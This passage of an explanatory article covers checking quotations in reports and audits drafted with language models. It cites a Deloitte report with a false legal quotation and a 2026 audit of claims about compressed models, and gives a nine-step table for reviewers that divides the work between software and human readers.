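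Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report that it had used a language model, but did not say that the model had caused the errors. The government department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the false quotation still mattered because it came from a case about unlawful welfare debts. A department deciding how to penalise people on welfare needs to know what a court has said about the limits of its power. Rudge objected that the report had misstated the law to the government.

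### Checking every source

An audit of published research also depends on the exact wording of its sources. Developers compress language models to run on cheaper hardware, and often state that the compressed version is as good as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 17 such statements from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, and ruled one ineligible. None of the other 16 sources specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or released the individual test answers needed to check the claim. Five reported too little for any numerical assessment.

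Singh stresses that the audit evaluates the evidence for each claim and doesn't label any claim false. The exact wording therefore matters because an auditor has to establish what was claimed in each source before judging whether the evidence was sufficient.

In an invented example, a table headed "Accuracy recovered (%)" has a cell containing 99.3, and someone enters the quotation "the compressed model recovers 99.3% of the original accuracy" in the records of such an audit. The number is right and the sentence describes the cell fairly, but the sentence doesn't appear in the source. The false quotation turns a reported measurement into a statement the writers might have qualified or avoided. A string search would reveal the error only if it covered the whole sentence, because the number does appear in the source.

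Spot checks would probably miss a single misquotation. If an audit quotes 16 sources once each and one quotation is false, a reviewer who checks four at random has only a 25% chance of checking the false one. Software can search the sources for all 16 quotations in less time than it takes to choose the sample.

### A procedure for the reviewer

The following procedure suits a memo, brief or audit file whose quotations come from known documents. Software compares every quotation with its source, so the reader can spend their time on questions of meaning.

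| Step | What software can settle | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the source | Whether the file is the same one the model received | Which version or edition is in force |
| 2. Check the conversion | Where two different conversions of the file disagree | What the original page shows at those places, and in any important table |
| 3. List the quotations | Every passage in quotation marks or set as a block | Borrowed wording that has no quotation marks |
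| 4. Compare the wording | Whether each quotation matches exactly, or apart from permitted formatting, brackets and ellipses | Whether a mismatch or a marked omission changes the meaning |
| 5. Check the location | Whether the words are on the cited page, if the file has reliable page numbers | Where to look when the page numbers are missing |
| 6. Identify the speaker | Little, apart from clear headings | Whether the words are the court's ruling, a dissent, a party's argument or a quotation from elsewhere |
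| 7. Read the context | Where defined terms and cross-references occur | Whether an exception, condition or later passage limits the quotation |
| 8. Judge the support | Whether every claim has a quotation | Whether the quoted words establish every point of the claim |
| 9. Check the current status | Whether a commercial database lists later decisions or amendments | Whether they affect the point at issue |

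The order of the steps matters, because judging whether a quotation supports a claim is useful only after software has confirmed that the words are in the source, and that confirmation means little if the source is the wrong version. Models can help with steps 6 to 8 by pointing out passages that a reader should see, provided that software confirms those passages are in the document. Models shouldn't make the final decision, since they often accept a citation to the right case but the wrong page.

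The reader should apply steps 1 to 5 to every quotation. If there isn't time to read the context of them all, the reader should start with those that would do the most harm if wrong, such as a legal test, a deadline, a dose or a financial limit. A quotation can't prove that a contract has no clause on some subject. To check that claim, someone has to search the whole contract for the terms its drafters might have used, and then read the sections where such a clause would normally appear.

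When a quotation is found to be inaccurate, the reviewer should check what the source establishes and rewrite the claim to match, or remove it, before replacing the wording or deleting the quotation marks. The reviewer should also record the error and the correction, and check every other document that reused the passage. In *Lexos*, three of the false quotations had already been copied into a second brief.
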